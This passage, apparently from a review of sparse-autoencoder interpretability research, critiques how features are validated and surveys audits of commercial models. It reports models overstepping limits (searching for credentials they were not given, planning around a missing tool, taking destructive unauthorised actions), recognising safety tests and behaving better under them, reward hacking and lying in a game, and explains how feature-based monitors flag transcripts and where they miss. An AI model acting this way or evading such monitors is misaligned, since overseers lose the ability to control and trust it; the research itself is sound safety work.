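The adjective result is less surprising than the counter result. There is no particular reason to expect a feature that detects an adjective to make the model write another one, but the counter feature had an obvious use. The model may also store the count elsewhere, in which case the counter feature is a copy that the later layer doesn't need.

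### The right direction but no activity

When the true features are known, researchers often score an SAE by how closely its decoder directions match them. But the encoder determines when an SAE feature is active, so a feature can have the right decoder direction and never activate. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured how often this happens in a tiny network that compresses 32 features into eight numbers and represents 22 of them well.

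Bal trained a good SAE, with four features active at a time, and a deliberately poor one, with 13 active at a time. Bal paired each true feature with the SAE entry closest to it in direction, then presented the true feature alone 500 times and checked whether the paired entry ever became active. A second run used stricter settings to make the results repeatable.

| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
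| First run: matches that never activated | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Second run: matches with similarity of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Second run: of those, never activated | 2 | 3 |

The paper's abstract gives the failure rate as "up to 77%" of features that pass the 0.90 threshold, but that figure (17 of 22) counts all matches, including those below the threshold. Only one of the 17 failures passed it. The second run gives fairer figures of 9% for the good SAE and 17% for the poor one. Even these are fragile, since running the same code on Windows instead of Linux changed the poor SAE's result from 3 of 18 to 4 of 19.

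In the first steering test, Bal's matching ignored sign, so an entry pointing in exactly the opposite direction to a true feature counted as a perfect match. The code always steered in the positive direction, which for an opposite match pushed the true feature down. The network's final ReLU hid this change, so the measured effect was exactly zero. A routine check on a small model exposed the mistake, and Bal changed the code to record the sign of every match.

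With the sign recorded, all five failures in the second run had the same explanation. The tiny network had stored some true features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE used one entry for each pair. An entry's activation can't be negative, so each entry responded to only one member of its pair. Forcing the entry to a negative value raised the other member by 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the average unrelated feature.

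Bal concludes that a feature can be useless for monitoring something and still be good for steering it. That is true of these five entries, but only at negative values, which the SAE never produces. A matching rule that accounted for sign would have rejected all five, so they are better evidence against ignoring sign than against SAEs.

The audit covers only 22 features and two SAEs, each trained once per run. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a public GPT-2 SAE, with a looser threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of those seven never activated. Seven matches are far too few to estimate a rate for real models.

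### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues made three partly random SAEs to check whether standard tests can distinguish them from a fully trained one. In the first, the decoder directions are random and fixed, so training can adjust only the encoder. In the second, the encoder directions are random and fixed. The third, the "soft-frozen" version, lets each decoder direction change but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

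These are the results for one SAE design at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and 160 active at a time:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

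Single-feature probing ranks features by how much their mean activation differs between examples with and without a concept, then measures how accurately the top feature predicts that concept. A dictionary of random directions scored 0.69, where chance is 0.5, almost as high as the trained dictionary. With tens of thousands of directions, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A feature that predicts a behaviour well is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a real part of the model.

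The causal editing results come from RAVEL, which tests whether swapping features changes one fact and leaves related facts alone. In a series of single training runs, the trained SAE scored about 0.72 to 0.74 when 160 or more features were active, and the frozen decoder reached 0.57 to 0.62. (The table's 0.55 is an average over three runs.) As noted earlier, a method that changes nothing would score about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's random directions achieved roughly a quarter to a half of the trained SAE's gain over that baseline. The test also uses labelled examples to choose which features to swap, so it measures well-chosen groups and not single features.

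At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The frozen versions scored close to that, but no version performed well, so these results can't show whether training helps.

Only the soft-frozen version matched full training on causal editing, and it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as

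$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training is free to choose $u$, so $d$ can reach a similarity of about 0.6 to a true feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the soft-frozen SAE has almost no chance of matching a given true feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for a swap to work. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned part of at most 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

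The abstract's statement that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" also relies on comparing the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test. No single baseline did well on every test. Across all models and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing.

### Replies from defenders of SAEs

The scores themselves may be at fault. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, which he had helped to build. Two of its measures come from the research behind SHIFT, the experiment that removed gender features from a classifier. With 500 features removed at a time, both scores fell as an SAE trained for longer, though training should improve it. The most reliable test, a probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of five, could distinguish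 very different SAEs but was poor at separating similar ones. A crippled SAE can therefore score well because the test is flawed, so its high score doesn't show how good the trained SAE is.

A related control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that SAEs trained on random Pythia models often got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted this result but attributed part of it to the automatic scoring. Even a random network has features for single words, because the input words differ, and these features are the easiest to describe. The average score can therefore be high even though the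 random network has no features for anything more abstract.

This reply is reasonable, but if a high average score can come from single-word features, it can't show that an SAE has found features for deception or reasoning.

Another defence is that SAE features may be meaningful as groups even if single features are not. Korznikov and colleagues answer that with five features, the best crippled SAE was still only 3% to 8% behind in probing accuracy. But a concept may be spread over ten or more features, so this result doesn't rule out meaningful larger groups. Anyone who uses this defence still gives up the claim that single features are meaningful, which most people make when they label one feature and steer with it.

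Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". It undermines the argument that an SAE's features must be real because the SAE scores well on benchmarks. It does not undermine a removal test on a particular feature, since the effect of subtracting a direction is the same however somebody found that direction. Guo and colleagues show how much such a test adds. Where removing a feature had any effect, predictions from a probe got the sign right only 17% to 35% of the time. (This is partly the final-token problem described earlier.)

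Researchers studying a particular behaviour could use the frozen decoder as a control. They would rank its random directions on the same transcripts, remove the top ones, and check whether removing the learned features has a larger and more specific effect. Random features from the trained dictionary, the usual control, are a weaker control because nobody has selected them for anything.

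## Audits of large commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic have searched their own commercial models for features that cause misbehaviour. They ranked features by activation, amplified or suppressed the best candidates, and graded what the model wrote. These audits cover behaviours that matter in practice, such as breaking rules and giving dangerous advice. But nobody knows the true causes in advance, so the conclusions depend heavily on the controls.

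### A model trained on bad advice

In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features that cause it.

The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. When they asked a copy trained on wrong answers about car maintenance for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

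They measured misalignment with 44 prompts unrelated to the training data. GPT-4o graded each coherent answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it was, and answers graded 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

The researchers used the GPT-4o SAE mentioned earlier, which has 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had raised their activation on the evaluation prompts, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.

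They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features, using a vector 0.4 times as long as the model's typical activations. They took the 40 features that caused the most misalignment and tested each at 15 strengths. For each one, they used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. These are the ten features with the strongest effects:

| Feature | Rank on evaluation prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data |
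| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic fictional characters | 55 | 47 |
| Opposite of common sense | 340 | 795 |
| Fictional conflict | 274 | below 1,000 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The ranking was helpful but rough. Four of the ten features were in the top 100, where chance would put about one of them. But the nine features whose activation rose most are all missing from the table, and anyone who had steered only the top 20 would have found just the toxic persona feature. (OpenAI's later attribution method, described earlier, was an attempt to do better.)

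The last column gives the features' rankings when the researchers used only examples from the fine-tuning data, without the evaluation prompts. The four strongest features still ranked in the top 100 out of 2.1 million. An auditor who didn't know what misbehaviour to expect could therefore have shortlisted them, but would still have needed some measure of behaviour to test them by steering.

### The toxic persona feature

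In ordinary text, the toxic persona feature is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation distinguished these role-play jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with a ROC-AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. When the researchers amplified the feature, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character.

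Subtracting the feature's direction from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. This is a fairer test than amplification, because Wang and colleagues had shortlisted features for making a good model worse, and the measured effect of the best of 1,000 candidates will tend to exceed its true effect. The result is also some evidence that the misaligned models depended on the feature. But subtraction is different from removing the feature, since it could push a model back towards good answers even if the direction had no part in the original misbehaviour.

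Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning would activate this feature. The researchers amplified it in the original model and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each fine-tuning dataset. Its predictions improved on every bad-advice dataset and got worse on almost all the good-advice ones. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by activating the feature. The experiment doesn't prove that this happened, but the feature's activation did rise, which is consistent with this explanation.

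Amplifying the feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while the sarcasm and satire feature could cause factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mix of bad behaviours, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixes. The claim in the paper's title that persona features "control" emergent misalignment is therefore reasonable for the overall misalignment score but too strong for the mix of behaviours in each model.

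In the main experiments, monitoring the change in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It also gave early warning, since the activation rose when only 5% of the training answers were wrong and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health advice and 75% for code.

However, the feature was not very active in models fine-tuned on answers written by people, and some of these models also gave misaligned answers. Many of those misaligned answers were close to incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon. Even if they are right, low activation in this feature doesn't show that a model is safe.

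They also describe their case as relatively easy. They knew the misbehaviour in advance, a grader could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the relevant features were likely to be among the biggest changes.

### Features whose activity fell

In December 2025, OpenAI published a follow-up on the 1,000 features at the other end of the ranking, whose activation had fallen most. Amplifying some of them made the misaligned models behave well again. The feature whose activation had fallen furthest had the strongest effect. Amplifying it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. All the other features that restored good behaviour also made the models less coherent.

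This feature is active on instructional writing. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. The researchers named it the "assistant persona" feature.

Many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused only limited misalignment when subtracted in the original model. Subtracting the assistant persona feature made the model's answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical", according to GPT-5. OpenAI therefore distinguishes between features that drive misalignment and features that protect against it.

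Subtracting the assistant persona from a good model did not cause misalignment, so losing that persona was not enough to cause the misalignment. A feature can therefore repair a behaviour even if its absence did not cause the problem. The combination of a stronger toxic persona and a weaker assistant persona may matter more than either change alone, but testing this would require changing both together.

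### A partial replication in open models

GPT-4o's weights and this SAE are private, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments. Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme ran a similar study on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both on bad medical advice and recorded the average change in activations just before the answer began. From each layer tested, they took the 200 features whose decoder directions were closest to this change. They steered with these features on 32 two-choice questions, then used the results and the features' labels to pick ten features per model by hand.

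The chosen features included an evil persona, psychological manipulation, cruelty and sarcasm, much as in GPT-4o. In a removal test, setting the ten features to zero in a single layer substantially reduced the rate of misaligned answers while the text stayed coherent. Some misalignment remained, so other parts of the model also contributed. The removal test is better evidence than negative steering that the misaligned answers depend on these features, though only as a group of ten and not individually.

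Many of the same features also became stronger in models fine-tuned on good medical advice, though by a smaller amount. Part of the increase therefore seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind, so it is better to compare a model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice.

The choice of SAE also mattered. In Llama, SAEs trained on general text yielded far fewer relevant features than SAEs trained on chats. OpenAI's SAE was trained only on general text but still yielded several, perhaps because it had 16 times as many features.

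### Flagging transcripts during training

Anthropic uses SAE features to monitor its models during training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model in April, describes the process. An automated system wrote pairs of texts with and without a concept, and used them to find features for a list of concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). The researchers added features they had noticed while reading transcripts.

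They then took regular samples of transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the researchers discarded those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. They filtered the rest for worrying behaviour and read the most worrying clusters themselves.

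Even with a 99th-percentile threshold, false alarms add up across features. If 50 unrelated features each flagged 1% of transcripts, they would together flag about 39% of them. Taking the maximum also makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged. The later filtering therefore has to remove many false alarms, and its quality depends on how well Claude can tell a behaviour from a discussion of it.

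The system found real problems. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files about how its work would be scored. In another case, a fault in the training set-up left the model without a tool it needed, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model planned a way around the restriction. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that the system revealed, but never used the features directly as a training signal.

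These examples show that the features can help people find transcripts worth reading, but not how many bad transcripts the system missed or whether the features contributed to the behaviour.

### When more and less both reduce the behaviour

Anthropic also used steering to test what such features do. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview searched for login credentials that it had not been given, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. The researchers reran the session many times from the same point at different steering strengths. Amplifying the feature strongly reduced the searching, although its label and its activity during the search might suggest the opposite effect.

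Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching. The researchers graded refusals separately and found that amplifying the feature made the model stop, describe the task as unsafe and decline to continue. When they suppressed it, the model worked on the task by ordinary means without considering the risky approach. The refusals appeared at steering strengths well below those that made the text incoherent, so damage from steering seems a less likely explanation.

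In some other settings, moderately amplifying the features made the bad action more common, but stronger amplification made it rarer because the model refused. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden action and a negative judgement of it, so that a small increase makes the action more salient and a large one triggers refusal.

The evidence for this explanation is limited and less convincing than the steering results themselves. The researchers compared the feature's direction with emotion vectors they had built from stories about characters feeling those emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, such as "disgusted" and "enraged". But the highest similarity was only 0.13, so each emotion's vector accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length.

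The results of strong amplification alone would suggest that the "unsafe and risky code" feature protects against unsafe actions. Suppressing the feature suggests the opposite, and suppression comes closer to measuring what the feature was doing in the original session.

### Activation shifts and hand-picked candidates

OpenAI's method assumes that the features whose activation changes most during training are good candidates for causing the change in behaviour. Anthropic looked for this relationship across all of Mythos Preview's post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. It found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activation shifted and how much steering with that feature changed behaviour. The effects of individual features also often changed during training, so the same level of activation could have different effects in two versions of the model.

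The card gives no figures for this comparison, so it is hard to know how strong a relationship the researchers could have missed. The two companies' results are still compatible, because OpenAI studied a brief fine-tuning on one kind of bad answer, while post-training is long and changes many behaviours at once. In some cases, Anthropic learned more by searching the training data for the commands the model had used, which turned up examples in which similar actions were directly rewarded.

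For destructive actions, such as irreversible changes that the user hadn't authorised, the researchers instead chose candidates by their descriptions, picking SAE features, emotion vectors and personality-trait vectors that they expected to be relevant. They then cut real transcripts just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there with each candidate amplified or suppressed.

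Amplifying the vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while amplifying those for frustration, paranoia or perfectionism made them rarer. This is probably because the calm vectors made the model think less before acting. In transcripts without steering, the calm vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones, so the observational and steering results agreed.

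Few people would have guessed that calmness makes a model more destructive. Choosing candidate features by their labels will miss such surprising causes unless the list is broad, as this one was. OpenAI steered with 1,000 features regardless of label, an approach less likely to miss them, but these made up only 0.05% of its dictionary.

These experiments used early versions of Mythos Preview, in which the behaviours were more common. Because features' effects changed during training, the results may not apply to the final model. Anthropic's SAEs are also private, so outside researchers can't train a second SAE from another seed to check whether the same features appear.

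### Suppressing signs of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour may have depended on this recognition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model reports an attempt to test this by suppressing ten SAE features.

The researchers chose four of the ten by comparing an early version of the model with the final one and ranking features by how much their activation had risen on tests of misbehaviour. Several of the top-ranked features concerned fake or fictional content, which suggested that the model had become more sensitive to artificial scenarios. The chosen four were labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

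They found the other six by less systematic methods, such as looking at which features were active when the model mentioned being tested. The six included "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God". They also built four contrastive vectors, each from a pair of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt said that the assistant was undergoing testing and the second said that it was having a conversation.

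They subtracted each of the 14 vectors in turn while the model responded to scenarios that tempted it to misbehave:

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, vector suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

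On the invented temptations, every vector made the model mention a test less often, but most either raised misbehaviour to between 1% and 5% or did not raise it. One per cent is a single prompt, so only the larger increases are good evidence of an effect. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features, using vectors of the same length as those for the chosen features. This caused no misaligned actions and reduced mentions of a test by less than suppressing the chosen features did.

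The control makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would cause misbehaviour. It is imperfect, though, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, as the earlier comparison of strength controls showed. The contrastive vectors also varied in length, so the random features were not matched to them.

Even with the most effective vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the invented temptations and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. Test recognition therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, which in some cases made it worse than Sonnet 4.

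Anthropic then examined whether the features mattered without steering. It sampled ten answers to each of the 100 invented temptations from the earlier version and checked whether the four ranked features could predict which answers would be misaligned. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. The steering result is good evidence that changing these features can change the behaviour, but the evidence that they explain much of the model's ordinary behaviour is weak.

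The label "evaluation awareness" is also uncertain. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature had some of the largest effects in longer automated conversations, where it increased several kinds of worrying behaviour more than suppressing random features did. Much of the increase came from the model complying with harmful instructions. A model that had become less suspicious in general might do the same, even if it had no representation of being tested.

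Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) raises the similar possibility that the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, suppressing that consideration would also remove a safeguard that works in real use, and the experiment would exaggerate the gap between tests and deployment.

For Opus 4.6, the researchers used only contrastive vectors, so their results provide little evidence about SAE features. Suppressing one of the four vectors moderately increased misbehaviour in automated conversations, while misbehaviour stayed near zero in scenarios about sabotage, crime and blackmail. However, a separate tool still detected frequent signs of evaluation awareness in the blackmail scenarios after suppression. The model may still have recognised many of the tests, so a small effect doesn't show that recognition was unimportant. The audit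 of Mythos Preview also used contrastive vectors and found moderate increases in misbehaviour.

### Deception features that were active too late

In one case from the Opus 4.6 audit, active features first suggested the wrong cause. The researchers gave the model a tool that returned the wrong answer to a mathematics problem, 492 instead of 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

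Anthropic used an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output. The graph showed that the tool's result and the model's own calculation had competing influences on the answer, and that the calculation's influence was stronger. The model had completed this calculation while reading the question. Anthropic concluded that the model gave the corrected number because of this earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive.

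The deception features became active on tokens after the model had written the corrected answer, so they could not have caused it. The researchers think the model registered the mismatch at that point, and results from two other methods fit this interpretation. A ranking of features over the whole transcript would have found a real association between deception features and a false statement about the tool. Only the timing and the attribution graph showed that the statement influenced the features, rather than the reverse.

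### Describing activations in words

For the Mythos Preview audit, Anthropic also trained a version of the model to take the activations at one token and describe in ordinary language what they represent. This tool, called an activation verbalizer, can describe ideas for which the SAE has no feature. In one training transcript, its descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens, although the model never wrote about grading and the researchers found no SAE feature for it. They suspect that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

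The tool's descriptions can also contain false details. Anthropic therefore gives more weight to ideas that recur across many tokens, which reduces the effect of random errors but not of repeated ones. On evaluation awareness, the descriptions agreed only weakly with a contrastive vector built to detect the same thing. The researchers did not test whether the hidden reasoning about graders affected the model's behaviour.

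The white-box sections of the cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) rely on natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. These descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but they are still observational evidence. To show that a described thought caused an action, researchers would need to turn the description back into a change in the activations, make that change while the model runs, and compare the result with that of a control change of similar strength.

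## Features labelled as deception: a case of conflicting evidence

A feature labelled "deception" may respond to text about deception and have no part in deceptive conduct, because labels come from the text on which a feature is most active. An honest news report about a fraud may mention deception in every line, while a lie may contain no sign of it, as when the secret leader of the Fascists in a political game says "I am a Liberal".

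Two teams changed features labelled as deception in Llama 3.3 70B and got results that look incompatible. One found that the changes barely affected lying, while the other found that they strongly affected what the model said about its own consciousness.

### Lies in a game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler. They gave each of 38 models an invented transcript, the role of Fascist Leader and a demand from other players that it name its party. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them. Every model lied at least once in its 2 to 30 runs.

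The researchers then searched a public SAE for Gemma 2 for features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech". Most of these were inactive in most of the lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active, and it may have been responding to the subject of the game. But the rules also mention deception, so a feature for text about deception should have been active at least on the rules. The paper doesn't say which tokens the researchers checked, so the other features' inactivity is hard to interpret.

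The SAE may still have kept the information about lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared lie detectors for Gemma-2-27B and found that those using SAE features did about as well as those using the raw activations, or slightly worse. Features that a search for "deception" would miss can therefore still carry information about lies.

For steering, DeLeeuw and colleagues switched to Llama 3.3 70B and hand-picked more than 100 features, including features for deception, scheming and identity. They set features to −1 and +1, the ends of the steering tool's scale, in a version of the game where a slug must pass as a snail. Setting the deception features to −1 never made the model tell the truth, although the form of the lie sometimes changed.

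Their controls were a run without steering and a feature for bananas. Suppressing the banana feature stopped the model mentioning bananas, so the tool could suppress a topic. They do not report testing random features or how many times they ran each feature. If suppressing a feature cut lying from 95% to 70%, a single run would still show a lie 70% of the time. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrects itself under steering, which could also hide an effect.

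An appendix lists some exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally stopped the lying but badly damaged the text. Maximising the feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. The labelled features may therefore have some effect on lying, although the researchers found no way to use them to stop it reliably without damaging the text.

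### Claims of consciousness

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. They steered six features related to deception and role-play at strengths from −0.6 to 0.6, with ten runs per setting. One of the six, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", has the same label as a feature that, when steered, did not stop the lying in the game.

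They also steered random combinations of two to four deception features, suppressing them in 50 runs and amplifying them in another 50. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of the runs with suppression and 16% of the runs with amplification.

The researchers argue that if the model's claims of experience were role-play, amplifying role-play features should have produced more of them. Since it produced fewer, they suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies experience. They also steered the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The model answered 44% truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. The researchers take this as a sign that the features affect honesty in general.

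However, they give no TruthfulQA score for the unsteered model. If it also scored 44%, suppression did not improve its truthfulness and amplification reduced it. In addition, TruthfulQA measures whether an answer is true, and a model can give a false answer without lying if it repeats a misconception it has learned.

The rival interpretation is that the features change the model's voice. With the features suppressed, typical answers were short and immediate, such as "Yes. I am here. Now." With them amplified, the model wrote longer denials about programs and algorithms, and in one answer described its own words as "a fabrication of awareness". Amplifying a feature for text about deception might well make a model describe itself as fake.

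Other work shows that this voice is easy to change. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight chat models about themselves with and without the chat template, the markers that show whose turn it is. Removing the template lowered the share of answers containing a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" from 53% to 36% and raised the share describing feelings from 1% to 15%. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), steering features labelled "AI self-disclaimer" made one small model write in a contemplative voice and another use a collective "we".

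But the voice reading isn't proven either. When Maczan subtracted a direction for disclaimers, disclaimers became rarer but descriptions of feelings mostly didn't become more common. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found that standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the general training text of the small models studied but common in the dialogues used to turn them into assistants. Trained denials are therefore no better evidence than trained affirmations.

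Berg and colleagues ran two specificity tests. In the first, they replaced the focusing prompt with a history task, a prompt about consciousness as a concept, or no preparation. The model never claimed experience in these conditions, whichever way they steered. So the effect depends on the focusing prompt, but both readings predict that. The prompt might create a state that the model then reports, or it might set up a meditative voice that the model adopts when the features are suppressed.

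The second test checked whether suppressing the features simply weakens the model's safety training. The researchers steered the features on violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts, with 20 runs each, and graded the answers from 1 to 5. Under suppression, the averages were between 1.00 and 1.35, which is good evidence against a general loosening of restrictions. Amplification had more effect than the paper's summary suggests, since the average toxicity score was 2.05, compared with 1.00 under suppression.

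The researchers report no results from steering random features, and steering can make a model more likely to say yes to any question. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a model correctly answered no to absurd questions every time without steering, but said yes up to 12–16% of the time with it. An effect of that size couldn't explain a rise to 96%, though the effect might be larger after a prompt as unusual as the focusing one.

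### Exploitation without deception?

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered the same model towards the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. (Berg led both studies.) They chose three features by contrasting the model's answers as a manipulative character with its answers as a kind one. For comparison, they chose three others by searching the feature labels for words such as "narcissistic". They ran each condition five times.

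| Condition | Dark choices in 12 situations (1–5) | Dark self-description (1–5) | Harm endorsed for little benefit | Harm endorsed for large benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |
| Contrast features added | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% | 50% |
| Contrast features subtracted | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% | 36% |
| Label-search features added | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% | 56% |
| Prompt to be Machiavellian | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% | 50% |

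Adding the contrast features raised the model's score for willingness to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage from 2 to 4. But its scores on two deception items, letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer, stayed at 1. Its answers also didn't change in a game where it could mislead another player about a payoff. The researchers conclude that exploitation and deception may use separate pathways.

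The game is weak evidence for this, because the model's answers in it didn't change even when a prompt told the model to manipulate people. The two deception items are better evidence. Under that prompt, the 12 items averaged 4.83, so their total was only two points below the maximum and each deception item must have scored at least 3. Scores on these items could therefore change, but steering didn't change them.

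Steering left deception unchanged only under a narrow definition that excludes two cases of deception by omission. Steering made the model more willing to let a useful misunderstanding persist, which the study classes as exploitation. It also made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which the study classes as a moral dilemma.

The researchers also conclude that features found by label search change what a model says about itself but not what it does. The first two columns support this, but the label-search features raised endorsement of harm about as much as the contrast features did. Subtracting the contrast features also raised it, which suggests that disturbing the model in general changes its answers to these dilemmas. The study included no random features as a control to check this.

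### Keeping a password secret

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used a relative of the SAE called a transcoder. Instead of rebuilding the activations it reads, a transcoder takes the input $x$ to a layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, and predicts the MLP's output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx c + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

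Its features therefore stand in for the layer's computation, which lets researchers trace how features in one layer influence those in the next.

The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, a secret word and told it to keep the word hidden. A user then asked for the word, and the researchers counted withholding it as deception. Most people would call this following an instruction to keep a secret, and the model didn't have to say anything false. The features they found fit that description. Of the 112 feature labels, only two mention deception, while dozens are variants of "secret" or "hidden".

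They kept a feature if steering it flipped the model's answer. They then compared the ten that occurred most often in 100 prompts with 100 random groups of ten from the rest of the list. Negative steering with the top ten made the model reveal every word it had been withholding, significantly more than with the random groups.

Every feature in the random groups had already flipped an answer, so this comparison can't show that the chosen features matter more than arbitrary ones. It also favours common features. The researchers steered by adding or subtracting five times a feature's current activation, which left inactive features at zero. The top ten features were active in 55% to 95% of prompts, so they had more chances to change an answer.

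Positive steering made the model hide the word in 21% of the cases where it had been revealing it, but reveal it in 50% of the cases where it had been hiding it. So these features don't simply control how secretive the model is, at least at the one strength tested.

### How much random directions change the score

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) shows why random controls matter here. The study steered Llama-3.1-70B with average differences between honest and deceptive activations, not with SAE features. In the instructed setting, the prompt included an instruction to deceive. In the spontaneous setting, it included only a reason to deceive, such as heavy fines if a factory's safety log mentioned an injury. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for fabrication (saying something false) and omission (leaving out something relevant).

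Without steering, the average omission score in the spontaneous setting was 49.7. Six random directions moved it to between 37.1 and 59.9 at strength 1. The best deception directions moved it much further, to 14.0 when subtracted and 87.8 when added. Without random controls, researchers could therefore mistake a ten-point change for a real effect, but a 35-point change is well beyond what the random directions produced.

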